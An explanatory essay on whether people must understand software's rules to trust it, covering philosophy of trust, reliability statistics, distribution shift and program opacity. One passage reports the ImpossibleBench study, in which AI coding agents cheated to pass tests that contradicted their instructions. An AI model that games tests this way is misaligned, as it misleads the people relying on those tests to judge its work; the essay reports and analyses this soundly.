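# Whether humans must understand the rules governing software to trust it

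## What is claimed, and what do trust, testing and rules mean here?

Software flies aircraft, screens loan applications and moves money between banks, and most of the people who depend on it cannot follow how it works. They rely on its record and its makers' tests. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. In *In Code We Trust*, the computer scientist David Bau (2017) claimed that people should not trust code, however well it does in tests, unless a person can understand some of the rules that govern what it does. Bau was thinking mainly of neural networks, the systems behind speech and image recognition, but he wrote of "code" in general, and the claim applies equally to a payroll program or one written by an AI system.

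### Programs, networks and tests

An ordinary program is a list of written instructions. For example, a program might identify leap years using these rules: a year divisible by 400 is a leap year; any other year divisible by 100 is not; any other year divisible by 4 is; and all remaining years are not. Anyone who reads these rules can work out the program's answer for 2400 without running it. Real programs can have millions of lines, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but the lines are still there to read, even if an AI system wrote them and nobody has read them.

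In a neural network, by contrast, the instructions programmers write only specify how to combine numbers. The program multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a photograph by a stored number, adds up the results, and passes the sums through more layers of the same kind until a final sum stands for "dog" or "not dog". Nobody chooses the stored numbers. They start out random, and a training procedure then goes through many examples with known answers, adjusting each number slightly to reduce the error. What the network does with a new photograph depends almost entirely on the final values of those numbers. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that to claim some understanding of one such network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers." This condition, in which a person does not or cannot follow a system's workings, is usually called opacity.

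A week before Bau's essay, the blogger Vicki Boykis (2017) made a related complaint in response to the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who had described trained networks as a new, "2.0" kind of software. She held that the best way to understand software is to understand how its authors wrote it and to have source code that one can change. A reader can understand very little from a table of 60 million learned numbers. Trained networks can also fail without anyone noticing, for instance by picking up biases from their training examples.

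Testing software means running it on chosen or sampled inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. This requires a specification, a statement of what the software should do that is separate from its code. For leap years, the specification is the calendar rule. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. A tester could try all 199 of those years and find no error, but the program would still get 2100 wrong. For this tester, 2100 is an untested situation, meaning an input unlike those the tests covered, so the results are not direct evidence of how the program handles it.

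A person who knew that the program counts every fourth year as a leap year would have foreseen the error in 2100. That is an understandable rule, a statement that a person can grasp and use to predict what the software will do in a range of cases. The rule describes what the program does, including its mistake, while the specification describes what the program should do. A person can find the mistake before 2100 by comparing the two.

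A network that recognises dogs has no equivalent of the calendar rule. Nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels show a dog, so testers compare the network's answers with labels that people have given to a sample of photographs. But Joshua Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people build or operate every software system for a specific purpose, subject to choices and assumptions. Despite the talk of black boxes, he calls algorithms "fundamentally understandable pieces of technology".

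Even before Bau, engineers' procedures reflected the idea that a person should be able to understand code before anyone relies on it. Alison Adam's *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans* describes a military aircraft company whose developers used a tool to generate flight-system code automatically from a high-level design. The generated code was cheaper and quicker to produce than traditional code and free of human slips, though nobody had proved it correct. But the developers had to follow military standards that required people to walk through the code and inspect it, which they could not do with generated code. The project did not exactly fail, but the developers never found a way to reconcile their code with standards written on the assumption that a person would read the code at every step.

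### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers would say that people can rely on a program but cannot trust it. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004), relying on someone means letting a more or less confident belief about what they will do shape how you act, which is not very different from relying on a bridge or a clock. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier proposed that trust also involves relying on the other party's good will. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on any kindness towards them. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Baier also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". For example,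 after a poisoning scare, shoppers may have no choice but to keep buying food at the local shop, even though they are suspicious of it.

If she is right about all trust, the answer to whether we should trust software is a trivial no, because a program has no good will towards anyone. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen notes that most later philosophers have dropped good will as the mark of trust (a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting warmth), but have replaced it with other things that only an agent can have, such as a commitment. Nguyen accepts that this is one form of trust and describes another, which people can have towards objects. On his account, to trust a thing to do something is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will.

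Nguyen's examples are mostly physical. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but examines it first, while on a pavement the same walker thinks about something else. An experienced climber gives no thought to whether the rope will hold. Similarly, someone who trusts an online calendar goes to whatever it lists, at the time listed, and assumes that an afternoon with no entries is free. Nguyen thinks that treating this as trust in the calendar's makers leaves something out. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, which the manufacturer's intentions don't settle. And with machine learning, the makers often do not understand how their own systems work. He does not recommend trusting freely, because dropping the checks makes trust dangerous as well as efficient. The workings of a search engine,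 for example, can change without its users knowing.

Nguyen's form of trust is the one that fits software. It means relying on a system without checking each result. For example, a bookkeeper trusts a spreadsheet when she sends its totals straight to the tax office without adding up the columns again by hand. That trust is warranted when there is good reason to expect the system to behave acceptably. Bau disputes that test results alone can supply that reason.

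A demand to understand software before trusting it can look self-defeating, because someone who had checked everything would no longer be trusting it. In *The Sociology of Secrecy*, published in English in 1906, the sociologist Georg Simmel placed confidence between knowing a person and not knowing them. Full knowledge, he wrote, "does away with the need of trusting", while complete ignorance makes trust impossible. In a passage that ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust* quotes, Baier reasons that an omniscient and otherwise omnipotent God would be unable to trust anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes an everyday version of the point, that past some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less they trust them.

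The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because checking and trusting can happen at different times. Nguyen distinguishes trust itself from a person's reasons for coming to trust. A climber may trust a rope because it has held many times, and no longer ask whether it will hold. He describes a training method in which beginners jump off the wall a little above their last anchor, repeatedly, until they are bored. By then they have plenty of evidence and have stopped thinking about it. Understanding a rule also does not require checking everything. Someone who knows how the leap-year program works has not worked out its answer for every year, and still has to rely on the machine to carry out the instructions. How much one should know beforehand may well depend on how much one is handing over. Simmel's grain merchant needs to know only that a buyer can pay the price, but he must know a business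 partner's character thoroughly before taking him on.

### The quarrel over alchemy

On December 18, 2017, the day Bau posted his essay, the *New York Times* ran a piece by the legal scholar Tim Wu about Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on software with no bank or government behind it. Wu saw its rise as evidence that people were placing "an increasingly deep faith in technology" because they feared human error. Bau understood the appeal, given how world leaders were behaving, but he doubted that the faith was well placed if nobody knew how the code worked or why it did what it did.

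He was also thinking of a dispute among AI researchers. Earlier that month, Ali Rahimi of Google had accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he wrote with Ben Recht ten years before. Rahimi said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had got real results, including metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, but they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi worried that researchers were now building systems to govern healthcare and mediate public debate on a similar basis, and he wanted those systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

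Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, answered the next day. The comparison was insulting, wrote LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, and, more to the point, wrong. Engineers usually get there before the theorists. The telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, so to complain that nobody yet had a theory of neural networks was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He thought the attitude dangerous too, because it had already led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, in favour of methods with tidier mathematics. To LeCun that was looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. (The blog post Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) took its title from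 the remark. Its author, who teaches cryptography, often compares that subject's own early days to alchemy.)

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Within hours, Rahimi replied that the rigor he wanted amounted to "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but warned that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist, much as there is no neat general solution for three bodies moving under one another's gravity.

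Bau sided with Rahimi, calling him the theoretician and LeCun the empiricist, but "theoretician" fits Rahimi poorly. A week before Bau's essay, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigor they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, instead of trying things until a score goes up. For example, they noted that just changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers during training can dramatically change the result. They described "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. According to Hutson, in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy*, Rahimi and his collaborators presented a paper the following April that documented examples of the problem and proposed ways to fix it.

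Bau suspected that his reasons differed from Rahimi's. "I do not worship the mathematics of rigorous theory," he wrote; he cared about the relationship between code and people. Rahimi and LeCun were arguing mainly about whether researchers understand their methods, such as why a training procedure arrives at a particular solution. Bau was asking whether anyone can foresee what the finished system will do. Even with a complete theory of training, a bank might have no idea why its network turned down a particular loan.

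### The argument

Bau acknowledges the case that testing is enough. Developers test deep networks far more than any employer tests a person hired for the same work, and many of his physician friends regard a rigorous clinical trial as the ultimate proof that a treatment is useful, whatever the theory of why it works. He gives a mathematical reason and a philosophical one for asking more of software. These can be separated into four premises.

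1. Tests reach a negligible share of the possible inputs. Modern AI systems respond to thousands of bits of input, a bit being a single 0 or 1. A mere 1,000 bits allow 2^1000 combinations, a number with 302 digits. The observable universe holds something like 10^80 atoms, and if every atom had another universe inside it the total would still be only about 10^160. Bau equates 1,000 bits with a few hundred bytes. It is in fact 125 bytes, about as much as two lines of plain text, so the explosion sets in even sooner than he said.

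2. The world changes, so past samples mislead. Nobody needs to try every input if a sample represents the rest, but a sample represents only the world that the testers drew it from. People alter the climate, upset governments and businesses, and replace their technology. Adversaries go to work on any new computer system as soon as it appears, trying to change the rules in order to beat it. Machine-learning researchers speak of distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ in kind from those in its tests.

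3. Understandable rules let people anticipate cases that nobody has tested. Humanity has never been able to try out every situation in advance, and in Bau's telling it invented philosophy, law, engineering and science in response. Case law and construction standards distil what seemed important in the outcomes people had already seen, so that they can decide well when something unforeseen turns up. Scientists state a hypothesis before they make the observation for the same reason.

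4. People should be the ones who decide whether to use a machine, and they can do that only by comparing its rules with what they want. "We are the deciders," Bau writes. To decide, people have to see whether the machine's way of acting matches what they think it should be doing. Then they can still anticipate its behaviour when it meets a situation that was in no test.

Bau concludes that good test performance is not enough, and that code should also follow rules people can understand and use to anticipate its behaviour. The premises about the number of inputs and the changing world are meant to show that test results need some supplement. He needs the premises about rules and about deciding to argue that this supplement should be understanding. He calls testing helpful and objects only to the idea that it could ever be exhaustive.

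Bau allows one exception. "If the world never changes and the state space is small," he writes, tests are enough. (The state space is the set of situations a system can be in.) A program that plays noughts and crosses would qualify, because the rules are unlikely to change and a computer can quickly check all 5,478 legal positions. Bau thinks people rarely write code for problems like that, because the purpose of code in the modern world is to keep complexity contained.

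Bau's demand is also more modest than it may first appear. He asks that "a person is able to understand some human-interpretable rules". One competent person is enough, so the millions who use the software need not understand it. The rules need not account for everything the code does, and nobody needs to have actually studied them. He does not say how deep the understanding has to go, or who the person should be when nobody has read the code, a situation he put himself in for an experiment in 2025. In 2017 he was sure that deep networks could follow understandable rules and still do what makes them impressive, but much less sure that it would be easy. He planned to make this the topic of his dissertation.

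## How much does testing show about cases that were not tested?

Bau's first premise is arithmetic, and it is correct. His 2^1000 possible inputs come to about 10^301. A computer that had run a billion billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^35 by now, or roughly one input in every 10^265.

A poll's accuracy depends on how many people the polling firm asks and how it chooses them, and hardly at all on how many it leaves out. A firm that questions a thousand randomly chosen voters gets about the same margin of error in Denmark as in the United States, which has more than fifty times as many people. If software testers can sample in the same way, they don't need to test a significant share of 10^301 inputs.

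### What a clean run of tests proves

Let p be the chance that a program fails on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. A single random test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run of tests is unlikely, so a tester who gets a clean run can rule out large values of p. By convention, testers rule out every value that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solving for p gives

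p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a program passes a reasonably large number of tests, n, without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 3/n of inputs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is 0.99% after 300 tests and just under 0.1% after 3,000.

The number of possible inputs appears nowhere in the formula. Three thousand clean tests support the same claim about a program that takes 20 bits of input as about one that takes 20 million. (The "95% confidence" describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a run this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty.)

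So a large number of possible inputs does not by itself make testing uninformative. Clinical trials, which impressed Bau's physician friends, also draw conclusions from a sample of possible patients. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, a failure rate below one in a thousand is probably good enough.

The number of tests needed rises quickly as the reliability claim gets stricter. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, the computer scientist Jackson (2009) notes that claiming at most one failure in a thousand with 99% confidence takes about 5,000 tests without a failure. If the testers have already found ten bugs, they need closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure. Jackson thinks finding bugs should make programmers less confident, because it is evidence that there are more to find, whereas many programmers take comfort in each bug they find because it leaves one fewer.

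### Rare disasters

The limit of 3/n becomes a serious problem when a single failure can kill hundreds of people. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the civil airliner standard as the most frequently quoted requirement, with fewer than one catastrophic failure condition allowed per 10^9 hours of operation. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

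Testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10^10 hours, on average, before failing. Testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

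Extrapolating from how fast a program improves as its makers fix bugs does little to get around this problem. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the makers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough for the aircraft, and each bug would take longer to find than the one before. For the six programs, finding just the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

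Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and did so independently, two of them would almost never fail together. But Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments the gain in reliability was much smaller than independence would imply. This is partly because some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so if one team's version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

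Software that makes decisions rarely is an exception, because testers need to accumulate decisions, and hours matter only because a flight-control system takes ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected testing time would fall to 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. For one input a month, it would be 16 days. They warned that the calculation is optimistic, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and somebody has to check whether every answer is right. Twenty years later, the computer scientist Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, still put the practical limit of random testing at around one failure per thousand demands. Testers of nuclear protection systems reached one in ten thousand, at great expense.

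Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers since 1993 had made very extensive simulated testing practical. That leaves doubt about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Even a trillion more tests would not remove any small chance that the marking program passes wrong answers. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of reactor-protection code and to an air traffic control network.

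*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while accepting that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini's analysis suggests that testing alone cannot explain why anyone believes an airliner's software is good enough. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t hours without failing, they should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. To expect a billion more hours at even odds, the observer must already have watched it run for a billion. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to last a million must have more or less believed that before the tests began.

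This supports Bau's view up to a point. If people are justified in believing that critical software is extremely reliable, most of the justification must come from something other than testing. It might come from understanding the program, from a mathematical proof that covers every input, or from the track record of the methods used to build it. Littlewood and Strigini found the last of these unconvincing. If a company has used its method on ten projects and all ten turned out ultra-reliable, their formula gives an 11/12 chance, with no other information, that the next one will be too. The remaining 1/12 chance that it won't be is too high for a flight-control system.

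### Counting miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure formula to deaths involving self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

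That assumes a perfect record. If the cars were about as deadly as human drivers and the company wanted to measure their death rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. For injuries and ordinary crashes, which are far more common, a few million miles without an incident could be enough. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could establish its cars' safety in terms of deaths by test-driving them before selling them.

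Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which now has far more than 100 cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, about 100 million of them in the first half of that year. That total is close to 275 million, but it isn't the demonstration Kalra and Paddock described, because theirs required that nobody die, and Waymo's headline safety figure counts deaths together with serious injuries. Even at 200 million miles a year, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take another four decades.

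The miles do support a comparison for serious crashes. In Waymo's data, its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A difference this large takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that proving a 20% improvement in deaths would take 5 billion miles, but criticises this and similar estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, looked at a broader class of crashes, those a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers.

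Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic was right, but good evidence still arrived within ten years. It came after release, from cars carrying paying passengers. That may be acceptable for a taxi, because the first million miles could do only limited harm, but it would be a poor way to learn whether a reactor is safe.

### Between the tested points

The statistics so far measure how often a program fails, but people often want to know whether it will fail on one particular input that nobody tried. In most engineering, tests of similar cases help a great deal. Rushby's *Calculating the Behavior of Software* gives the example of troops marching over a bridge. If the bridge holds a heavy column, it will hold a lighter one, because physical systems are continuous and a small change in the load changes the bridge's response only slightly.

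Software consists of billions of discrete choices, in which one thing happens if a condition holds and another if it doesn't, so two nearly identical inputs can trigger entirely different instructions. Jackson recounts that an officer calibrating a fuel valve on the warship USS Yorktown typed a zero into a database program, and the ship's whole control and navigation network went down. No amount of testing with big numbers would have exposed the fault, because zero is not a heavier load than one or two. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini note, software engineers generally can't build in a safety margin, as a bridge designer does by making the beams thicker than necessary.

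A neural network that classifies one image correctly can misclassify another that looks the same to a person. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues got image-recognition networks to misclassify photographs by making changes too small for a person to notice. These networks mostly multiply and add, so making one pixel slightly brighter changes the sums only slightly, but small changes to many pixels can add up to a different classification.

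The software engineer Bertrand Meyer makes the logical point with a quiz, in BLOG@CACM's *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*. A function gives 0 for 0, 1 for 1, 4 for 2, 9 for 3, 16 for 4 and 25 for 5. What does it give for 6? Nearly everyone says 36. Meyer offers 34, from the formula

−10 + 5x + |2x − 3| + |2x − 7|,

where the vertical bars mean "ignore any minus sign". It matches all six of the given values exactly. At 6 the two rules differ by 2, and at 1,000 the square is a million while Meyer's formula gives 8,980. He also has a curve that fits the six values very closely and gives 35.6. More examples would rule out these particular rivals, but one can always construct others. In his words, "Six inputs, or six thousand, do not resolve the question."

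Meyer adds that each answer is as good as the others, which seems too strong. If a programmer was asked to write a squaring function and the result is right for six inputs, it is very probably a squaring function, because hardly anybody would write the other formula by accident. But this reasoning relies on knowing something about how people write programs, so it doesn't apply to a trained network, whose rule nobody chose. Training produced one of the many rules that fit the examples, and it has no particular tendency to produce the one a person would have guessed.

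Random sampling doesn't require testers to work out the rule. A tester who draws inputs from actual use can estimate an upper limit on the share that fail without knowing which ones. A failure rate describes scattered mistakes reasonably well, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that will affect everyone on the same day. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year would pass any random sample of years from 1901 to 2099, but every copy would fail at the end of February 2100.

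### When use stops resembling the tests

Every calculation so far has assumed that the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the program will receive. Rushby says statistical testing requires the tests to reproduce the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs in real use. Bau's second premise is that this mix changes. He wrote that a sample can accurately summarise a distribution only "under the assumption that the world never changes."

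Suppose a program has passed 3,000 random tests, so its failure rate on familiar cases is at most 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of the cases it handles are of a kind the tests never included. The test results have no bearing on these cases, so the program could fail all of them. The limit on its overall failure rate is then 95% of 0.1%, plus 5%, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times the original limit. Running another million tests on the old mix of cases would barely lower the new limit.

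The same sum also shows that Bau overstated the point. The world always changes a little, and a sample stays useful as long as the share of new cases is small compared with the failure rate that people can tolerate. A shop whose customers change by 1% a year can go on using its tested program for predicting sales. For an airliner that must not fail more than once in a billion hours, a change affecting one hour in a million is already far too much. (If the program could recognise the new cases and pass them to a person, the old guarantee would still hold for the rest.)

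The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers covers only the places where the cars operate. According to Quartz (2026), summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, they travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page acknowledged that its cities had no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human figures covered snow. The cars' record of about 159 million miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles therefore shows little about how safely they would drive in a blizzard.

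The program also changes over time. Waymo explains that its record pools many software releases because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for firm statistics. Pooling is common in safety research, and Waymo evaluates each new release separately before using it, but the zero-failure formula strictly applies to one fixed program. Littlewood and Strigini stress how little anyone can assume about a repaired program, because a fix can introduce a new fault with no limit on how bad it might be. The only way to gain confidence in the fix from the program's behaviour is to run it for a long time without failure.

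Adversaries are the extreme case of a changed world. If a program fails on one in a billion of its 10^301 possible inputs, about 10^292 inputs break it. Ordinary users, who send inputs more or less at random, will almost never hit one. An attacker needs to find only one and can then send it every time, making the program fail 100% of the time. For the same average failure rate, a larger input space contains more failing inputs that tests can miss.

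As in Meyer's quiz, trained networks can perform alike on the tested cases and differ on others. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random numbers that training started from. The 50 networks scored almost identically on the standard test, but their scores varied considerably more on pictures that were blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded. Networks that diagnose eye disease from photographs showed a similar pattern with images from a type of camera not used in training. The standard test scores would therefore not have helped a hospital choose the network that works best with a new type of camera.

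In later work, Miller, Taori, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data in *Accuracy on the Line*. Scores tended to fall after the shift, but the models that had scored better on familiar data usually still did better. Exceptions included a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Teney, Lin, Oh and Abbasnejad (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the ranking can even reverse on some real data, so that choosing the model with the best test score means choosing a worse one for use. They suspected that earlier studies had missed this because of how they selected their models. An ordinary test score is therefore often a decent guide to performance under new conditions, but nobody can tell from the score alone when it will mislead.

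### Systems shaped to pass the tests

The formula also assumes that the tests had no influence on the program. In practice, developers test, make changes and test again until everything passes. Suppose a team produces one version after another, each of which fails on 1% of inputs, and gives each a fresh set of 300 random tests. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing. By the fourteenth version, the chance that at least one has passed is slightly better than even. Even if nobody cheated and every test was fair, a claim of 95% confidence is unjustified when the team reports only the version that passed.

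Reusing the same tests can be even worse, since a program might simply store the right answers, though it isn't always. Ben Recht, Rahimi's co-author in the alchemy dispute, and his colleagues studied how years of competition had affected results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare their networks since about 2010. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), they built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that did best on the old photographs also tended to do best on the new ones. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because the networks had been tuned to the old test.

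Passing tests shows little about untested cases when software is built only to pass those tests. One of Meyer's first assignments in industry was to evaluate a system from an outside contractor. The system perfectly handled the 15 test cases specified in the contract but did little else. The company had to pay but took its next projects elsewhere, according to BLOG@CACM.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code with little human direction, now do something similar. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave these agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so any pass counted as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the time in one version of the experiment. More capable models generally cheated more.

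Even a far lower rate would matter to anyone relying on the tests. If an agent completed a thousand tasks a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat on about eight a day, and those eight would pass the tests like all the others.

People used software to cheat tests long before there were AI agents. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 480,000 diesel cars that detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. During the test the emissions controls worked fully. On the road the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official results were accurate for the test conditions, but repeating the same test would never have revealed the emissions on the road.

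Another kind of test exposed Volkswagen. Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the three, both Volkswagens, exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by factors of 5 to 35. The researchers could discover this without understanding the software, because they tested the cars in a way that it did not detect as a test. Explaining the result was harder. Regulators pressed the company for over a year before it admitted what it had done, and Contag, Li, Pawlowski and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), analysed the engine controllers' code and identified the conditions under which the cars switched from one mode to the other. Someone who knew those conditions could predict how a car would behave on a drive that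 nobody had measured.

Bau's first premise supports the need for something besides tests less strongly than its enormous number suggests. A few thousand random tests are good evidence about 10^301 cases if a failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable, use stays close to the tests, and nobody has shaped the program to pass them. His second premise gives much stronger support, especially once "the world" includes attackers, new releases of the program and anyone with a reason to look good in the test. The case is strongest for disasters so rare that no feasible amount of testing would reveal them even if the world did not change, which Bau said least about.

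## What does it take to understand a program's rules?

Bau's third premise is that understandable rules can fill the gaps that tests leave, because a person who knows the rules can anticipate cases that nobody has tried. But people who say they understand a program may mean different things, and some kinds of understanding would not help them anticipate those cases.

A person might know different things about the program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. They might know its code, which checks whether the year is divisible by 4. They might know the specification, which is the calendar rule. They might know the mechanism behind one output, such as why the program classifies 2100 as a leap year, which is that dividing 2100 by 4 leaves no remainder. Or they might know the reasons for the design. Perhaps the programmer was writing a payroll system in 1985 and saw no need to handle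 a date 115 years away.

A person needs both the code and the specification to spot the mistake. Knowing the programmer's reasons lets them see when the shortcut stops being harmless, for instance if a property firm reuses the code for 99-year leases. But according to Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, detailed specifications rarely exist because they take so much work to write, check and maintain that only particularly critical projects bother.

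### Slowing the machine down

Philosophers discuss this subject as "epistemic opacity", following Paul Humphreys. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote his definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". They take these elements to be the steps that justify believing the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits mean that people could never know all of these elements. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on the person. A program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who wrote it in machine code and already knows how the processor's circuits work, though it may be to everyone else.

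Very little modern software would count as transparent by this standard. Every program runs on a processor, and the engineer Dan Luu writes from experience in *Testing v. informal reasoning* that no human can hope to understand a modern high-performance processor well enough to reason about it informally. But a person who wants to know about the year 2100 can ignore the circuits. Bau asks only that someone can understand some of the rules, which requires much less than knowing every relevant step.

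Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) disagrees, arguing in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that examining every step of a long program could take longer than a lifetime, and that someone who finished might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Following one path through a program also shows little about the other paths. For example, it would be odd to claim to understand a program after tracing only an input that immediately produces an error message.

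Creel proposes three kinds of transparency, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, the program carries out. Climate models often lack it because their programmers add fixes over the years that have no basis in theory and only keep the model working. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries the algorithm out. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a balloon, and nobody would discover that by reading the program.

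Cosmologists working on a survey of dark energy ran into a gap between the first two kinds. They calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages and compared the results, which uncovered coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Their colleagues could have understood perfectly well what the packages were meant to calculate. (The comparison was a kind of test, so this is hardly a victory for reading over testing.)

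Size alone can also make code opaque. In *Hunting Zombies* (2026), Bau describes a contest called Teleport in which every line of the finished program is ordinary JavaScript, a widely known programming language. He thinks the code still becomes opaque, as a large neural network does, because "there is simply too much of it."

### Two instructions

Even a very short program can be hard to predict. The Collatz program starts with a positive whole number. If the number is even, the program halves it. If the number is odd, the program triples it and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1, and then stops. Anyone can read these rules in a minute.

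From 26 the program goes to 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes ten steps. From 28 it takes 18 steps to reach 1, and from 27 it takes 111. Starting at 27, it goes to 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94, 47 and 142, and keeps rising, with many falls on the way, to 9,232 at the 77th step before it comes down to 1. A child could check any of these steps, but nothing in the instructions suggests that 27 will take so much longer than its neighbours.

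A reader can foresee some of what the program does. If it starts from 2^1000, it will halve the number 1,000 times and stop. Any even number gets smaller at the first step. A number that is one more than a multiple of 4, written 4a + 1, is odd, so the program turns it into 12a + 4, then halves that to 6a + 2 and again to 3a + 1, which is smaller than 4a + 1 for every start except 1. So about three quarters of all starting numbers fall below where they began within three steps, including numbers far too large for anybody to test. This reasoning doesn't cover the remaining quarter, numbers of the form 4a + 3, which includes 27 (4 × 6 + 3).

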